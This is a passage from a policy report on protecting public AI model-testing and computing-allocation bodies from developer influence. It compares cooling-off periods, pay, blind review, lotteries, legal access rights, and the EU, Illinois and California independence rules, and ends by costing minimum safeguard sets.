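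The rule fails if she keeps a substitute, such as unvested options, a stake in a fund that owns the same company, or a friendly buyer's promise to sell the shares back. It can also deter recruits. Suppose an engineer holds 20,000 Northway shares at £40 each and expects them to fetch £100 after a stock market listing. Selling now would cost her £1.2 million in expected gains. A blind trust, in which a trustee manages assets without telling the owner, is little help because she knows it holds Northway shares until the trustee can sell them. A large institute could let her keep the shares and do research that doesn't involve judging any developer's model, but an institute with 15 staff probably couldn't.

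Publishing recusals protects votes from conflicts of interest and costs almost nothing. After each meeting, the body lists who withdrew, from which item, and who decided instead. But in the Swedish grant study described earlier, applicants with a link to a committee member still had an advantage even though that member had not scored them.

Disclosing an interest without stepping aside may even backfire. In an experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005), volunteers estimated the value of coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had a better view of it. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were high. These advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose this incentive, and the volunteers did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. Declaring an interest should therefore never replace stepping aside.

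### Cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period bars officials from working for certain companies, or from lobbying their old colleagues, for a fixed time after they leave. It is meant to protect the decisions officials make in office by making a future job less valuable as a reward.

Officials seem to care about post-employment restrictions. In the US federal government, some of these restrictions apply only above a certain salary. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Joseph Kalmenovitz, Siddharth Vij and Kairong Xiao, 2022) found that an unusual number of salaries were just below that threshold. It estimated that, in the agencies with the most power over well-paying industries, about a third of regulators gave up around 5 per cent of their potential pay to stay under it. This is good evidence that the prospect of future jobs influences officials, but it doesn't show that a ban makes their decisions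 fairer.

Bans also appear to change who serves. Marc Law and Cheryl Long (2011) found that utility commissioners in American states with such laws were less likely to move to the private sector afterwards, but also had less expertise and served shorter terms. *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection* (Raymond Fisman, Jetson Leder-Luis and colleagues, 2023) found that fewer new candidates ran for state legislatures after states introduced restrictions. A ban could easily deter more model testers, because they have better outside offers than most commissioners or politicians.

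Officials already find hiring hard. FedScoop reported that Kratsios told Congress he wanted the US centre to attract talented people for "tours of duty". A two-year tour followed by a one-year ban would take three years out of an industry career.

A narrower rule would cost less. It could bar departing testers for six months, with pay, from working for developers whose models they had judged. In a hypothetical example, ten testers earning £145,000 a year leave annually and each receives half a year's salary, which totals £725,000, or about 1 per cent of a £66 million budget. Even a paid ban fails if a tester can advise the same developer through a consultancy, or if nobody has the power to enforce it. For example, the committee that reviewed Rishi Sunak's move to Anthropic could only give advice.

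### Pay

Higher pay makes it easier to hire and keep people with no plans to join a developer. Giving 50 AISI specialists another £100,000 each would cost £5 million, or 7.6 per cent of AISI's £66 million budget. Employers' national insurance at 15 per cent would add £750,000, bringing the total to 8.7 per cent.

The same policy would be much harder for the US centre to afford. Giving 20 specialists another $100,000 each would cost $2 million, which is a fifth of its $10 million appropriation but 2 per cent of the $100 million that Obernolte thinks it needs. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on his committee, said she would have supported that amount.

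Ernesto Dal Bó, Frederico Finan and Martín Rossi (2013) tested how pay affects recruitment in Mexico, where a public programme advertised the same job at different salaries in different places. The higher salary attracted more able applicants, with no sign that they cared less about public service. But better pay doesn't reliably make people honest. Jeremy Foltz and Kweku Opoku-Agyemang (2015) found that after Ghana doubled police salaries, officers at road checkpoints put more effort into collecting bribes. Raising pay can therefore help an evaluation body recruit better testers, but the body still needs someone to check their work.

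### Blind review, registers and lotteries

Blind review protects the scoring of applications for computing time. Andrew Tomkins, Min Zhang and William Heavlin (2017) tested it at a computer science conference. Each paper had four reviewers, only two of whom could see the authors' names. The reviewers who saw the names were more favourable to famous authors, leading universities and leading companies. Papers from leading companies had about twice the odds of a recommendation to accept from these reviewers.

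The Hubble Space Telescope is a closer comparison because astronomers compete for a limited number of hours on it. In 2018 its managers removed names from proposals and put someone in each panel to stop discussion of who the applicants might be. That year, 8.7 per cent of proposals led by women succeeded, compared with 8.0 per cent of those led by men, after many years in which men had done better. One round with a gap that small proves little, though the direction is encouraging.

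Blind reviewers can't tell whether a team is able to do the work. A computing panel can partly solve this by ranking the proposals first and checking the teams' experience afterwards. It should be able to reject a team at that stage but not promote one, or the teams' names will influence the ranking.

A public register protects the control points that come after scoring, where reviewers have no influence. For each award, it should list the recipient, any company partner, the hours granted and used, the rank, and the reason for any override or renewal. The Ugandan newspaper campaign is evidence for publishing what people are owed, although other reforms also helped there. The register should cover awards of every size, because officials can avoid a reporting threshold by splitting a large award into several smaller ones.

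Lotteries suit proposals that reviewers can't rank reliably, and there may be many of those. Elizabeth Pier and colleagues (2018) asked 43 reviewers to score 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health and found no agreement between reviewers who had read the same application. All 25 had eventually won funding, so the reviewers might have agreed more if the set had included weak applications.

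In a hypothetical round, reviewers place 10 of 60 proposals in the top group and reject 30. The remaining 20 enter a draw for 8 places, so each has a 40 per cent chance. A chair who wants to help Northway's partner can no longer promise it one of those 8 places. She can still move a rejected proposal into the draw, or move one from the draw into the top group, so an auditor should check scores near those two boundaries most closely. The programme should also announce in advance which public random number will decide the draw.

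New Zealand's Health Research Council has used lotteries for some grants since 2013. Mengyao Liu and colleagues (2020) surveyed applicants and found that 63 per cent accepted lotteries for those grants, which support unusual ideas, but only 40 per cent accepted them for other grants. Most said the lottery had not changed how long they spent on their applications, so it may not save applicants much work.

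### Assignment, publication and money for evaluations

Under central assignment, an independent body picks the tester and pays it from a common fund, so a developer can't choose a lenient one. A similar reform in Gujarat made pollution auditors far more truthful. A developer can still block testing by refusing access, so central assignment also requires a legal right to test.

A duty to publish protects findings after testing ends. The law could require a report within 90 days of a model's release. A named official could withhold passages that would help an attacker if they gave written reasons, but the exception should expire after six months unless someone outside the body renews it. An order to stop all publication, like the one the US centre reportedly received, would then be unlawful.

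The record of clinical trials shows that a deadline needs a penalty. US law requires many trials to report results within a year. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre (2020) checked 4,209 trials that were due to report and found that 41 per cent had reported on time and about 64 per cent had reported at all. The regulator could fine the sponsors but had not yet fined anyone.

Funding fixed for several years makes it harder for a minister to punish an unwelcome report in the next budget, but there is little direct evidence that it makes testers more independent. It also lets an institute that does poor work keep its money, and inflation reduces what the money buys. With 3 per cent annual inflation, a budget frozen at £66 million would buy about 11 per cent less in its fifth year than in its first.

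### Legal access to models

The European Union has gone further than Britain or the United States in giving a public body access to models. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the European Commission may evaluate a general-purpose model if the information it has requested is not enough to judge whether the provider complies with the Act. It may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from its scientific panel. These investigative powers do not include a routine right to test every model before release.

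The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows testers to receive source code, model weights and access to the machines that host the model, including everything the provider's employees can access. The provider must not impose limits that materially impede an appropriate evaluation, so a two-hour limit or a cap on prompts could be challenged. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging so that the provider can't collect the test questions.

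The regulation's chapter on evaluations sets no deadline for publishing results. And a legal right to test a model is worth little if the Commission is reluctant to use it, for example because of pressure from a foreign government.

### How the new laws define independence

The EU, Illinois and California have recently written rules on who counts as independent enough to assess a developer. The two state laws concern private auditors, but a public institute could borrow their definitions for its own staff and contractors.

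The European Commission appointed the EU's scientific panel of up to 60 experts on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets renewable two-year terms, during which the experts may not work for a provider of AI systems or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare other interests, including relevant ones of close family, and the panel's secretariat publishes the declarations. The regulation does not specifically ban shareholdings.

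When the Commission appoints experts to evaluate a particular model, it also has to consider shared ownership, management or staff, and contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. These ties do not automatically disqualify anyone.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315, requires yearly audits from 2028 of developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train the most computing-intensive models. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed its published safety framework and met related duties, such as publishing a transparency report for each new model. The audit does not cover the act's rules on reporting safety incidents. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor,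 as the Gujarat factories did before the reform. The developer may also restrict note-taking and copying, which could make it hard for anyone to check the auditor's work later.

The developer must publish a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The report must list the people who worked on the audit and any conflicts of interest they had, and the developer must describe and justify its redactions as far as secrecy allows.

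California's conflict-of-interest rules are more detailed. From 2029, auditors who check AI systems for compliance with state law must join a public register. *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) forbids them to audit their own work or to take a job in which any interest or relationship "would reasonably be expected to impair" their independence. People who held a relevant post at the company in the previous 12 months may not work on its audit. Licensed accountants count as meeting these standards if they follow their profession's own rules. Auditors must also report any gaps in the access they received, which would reveal a test too short to find much.

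SB 813, which California's governor signed on the same day, lets the state designate "independent verification organizations" to assess AI risks, but doesn't require developers to hire them. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), these organizations may charge market rates to the companies they assess, provided the fee doesn't depend on the result. Each year, they must report changes in their funding to the legislature.

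| Rule | Who chooses the assessor | Earlier or current ties | Jobs afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU scientific panel | Commission | No job or conflicting contract with a provider during the term; other interests declared | No ban |
| EU model evaluators | Commission | Ownership, staff and recent contracts weighed | No ban |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | No financial interest either way | No ban |
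| California AB 1405 | Not specified | No interest likely to impair independence; 12-month gap for former staff in relevant posts | No ban once the audit ends |
| California SB 813 | Not specified; hiring one is voluntary | State to set criteria on conflicts and control | Not settled in the act |

The definitions would lead to different results for the same hypothetical auditor. She left Northway 13 months ago, is negotiating to return, and works for a consultancy that earns most of its income from Northway. AB 1405 would exclude her because it forbids job talks during an audit, and it would probably disqualify the whole consultancy because of its income from Northway. SB 315 has no rule on her old job or the talks. It also doesn't define "financial interest", so the consultancy could argue that having Northway as a client is not an interest in Northway. The Commission would have to consider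 the contracts and could refuse her.

None of these rules would stop her from approaching Northway after the audit. Earlier versions of AB 1405 would have barred her from taking a job there for 12 months, but legislators dropped the ban. The EU is stricter with outside experts who read confidential files on a provider's behalf than it is with evaluators. These experts must tell the Commission if they join that provider, or another company in its markets, within three years of the investigation. A similar duty for evaluators would deter fewer applicants than a ban and would give auditors the dates they need.

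### Outside checks

A civil society seat on an allocation panel or an institute's board can protect decisions about criteria and priorities, on which companies are otherwise the best-informed outsiders. Wei and colleagues recommend wider access for civil society and independent sources of funding. In the Indonesian road experiment, inviting more villagers to meetings had no measurable effect on total missing spending, so a seat without money or information may achieve little.

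Many American states pay a consumer advocate to examine electricity companies' accounts and argue for lower prices. Adam Fremeth, Guy Holburn and Pablo Spiller (2014) found that regulators in states with an advocate allowed utilities lower returns, though these states may differ in other ways. An AI body could similarly give each civil society member a paid analyst and confidential access to scores or test logs. The safeguard fails if the director chooses the groups, or if they depend on a funder with a stake in a developer.

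Whistleblower protection can help expose decisions that leave no public record, such as an instruction to a tester to drop a finding. SB 315 requires large developers to let staff report concerns anonymously, update the person who reported each month, and give officers and directors quarterly summaries, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Those rules cover developers' employees, but AB 1405 offers a model for testers because it bars audit firms from using employment contracts to keep staff from reporting breaches to the authorities. A public institute's secrecy agreements should allow the same kind of report and name an official cleared to receive classified complaints.

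Rewards may also encourage employees to report wrongdoing. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) found that employees exposed 41 per cent of large American corporate frauds in health care, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. Whistleblowers in health care can often claim a share of the money the government recovers. A biased test report rarely leads the government to recover money, so an AI body would have to offer whistleblowers a fixed reward or at least guarantee their jobs.

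Whistleblowers and civil society groups still need someone who can demand documents. Auditors who answer to the legislature are better placed to do this than an institute's own auditors, because the minister who runs the institute can't dismiss them. In Britain, removing the head of the National Audit Office takes a vote of both Houses of Parliament. The Government Accountability Office does similar work for the US Congress. Such auditors often lack staff who can interpret test logs, and they can do little if officials classify the logs and refuse them clearance. The law that creates an evaluation body should therefore give these auditors access to its classified logs.

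### When the safeguard is captured

Anyone who wants to control a public body also has a reason to control its safeguards. SB 813 requires California to consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know how the models work, and competition between their companies may stop any one of them from dominating. But all the companies would benefit from easy standards, so the state should publish the engineers' proposals and record who suggested each criterion.

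The first version of SB 813 carried a greater risk because it would have given developers a strong reason to find the most generous certifier. If a private certifier had approved a model, courts would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the person suing proved otherwise. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that legislators later removed this presumption. Under the final act, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but doesn't decide it.

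Independence rules can also serve as a pretext for removing experts. In 2017 Scott Pruitt, then head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, barred scientists who held the agency's research grants from its advisory committees. He said this would make the committees more independent, but he did not bar scientists with industry funding. Many academics had to choose between their grants and their committee seats, and a federal judge struck the policy down in 2020. In AI, Collin Burns was removed from the US centre, reportedly because he had worked at one particular developer. The government was in a dispute with that developer at the time.

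A fair rule names the disqualifying interests before anyone is appointed, applies equally to every developer, and gives anyone it excludes written reasons and an appeal to someone outside the body. Counting the people a proposed rule would exclude also helps. If 35 of an institute's 50 testers have worked for a developer in the past five years, a five-year ban would remove 70 per cent of its testers. A one-year ban on judging a former employer's models might affect six.

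Developers can also misuse a right to object. EU rules let a provider challenge the experts evaluating its model, so a company could try to remove a strict one. The Commission may end an appointment because of an objection only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't meet the legal criteria, which is a sensible defence against tactical complaints.

### A minimum set for a small body

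A regional computing cluster or a testing group with fewer than 20 staff can't afford separate teams. It should at least have:

- a written purpose and a list of who decides at each control point;
- no developer shares for the director or chair, and published recusals for everyone else;
- a public register of awards or tests, with overrides and cancellations explained;
- names removed from applications, and a lottery for those that reviewers can't separate;
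- outside reviewers who rescore or repeat a random sample every year;
- a complaints contact in another public body.

In a hypothetical example, three outside reviewers each rescore 30 applications at £200 a review, which costs £18,000. Part-time help with the register costs another £15,000. The total of £33,000 is about 1 per cent of a £3 million budget.

### A minimum set for a large body

An institute like AISI, or a national computing programme, should do all of this and add:

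- a legal right of access to models, if it tests them;
- a statutory deadline for publishing, with narrow exceptions that expire;
- a budget fixed for several years and adjusted for inflation;
- random assignment of testing teams, with a second team repeating some of the work;
- competitive pay, and a short, paid cooling-off period;
- civil society members with their own analysts;
- protected channels for whistleblowers, including for classified complaints;
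- regular audits by a body that answers to the legislature and has clearance to see everything.

For a hypothetical institute with AISI's budget, the pay rise would cost £5.75 million including national insurance, and the paid cooling-off periods £725,000. If repeat tests cost £2 million and two civil society analysts £200,000, the total would be about £8.7 million, or 13 per cent of the budget, with the pay rise making up two thirds of it. A government that can't afford higher salaries could still legislate for access, publication and outside audit, which would cost far less.
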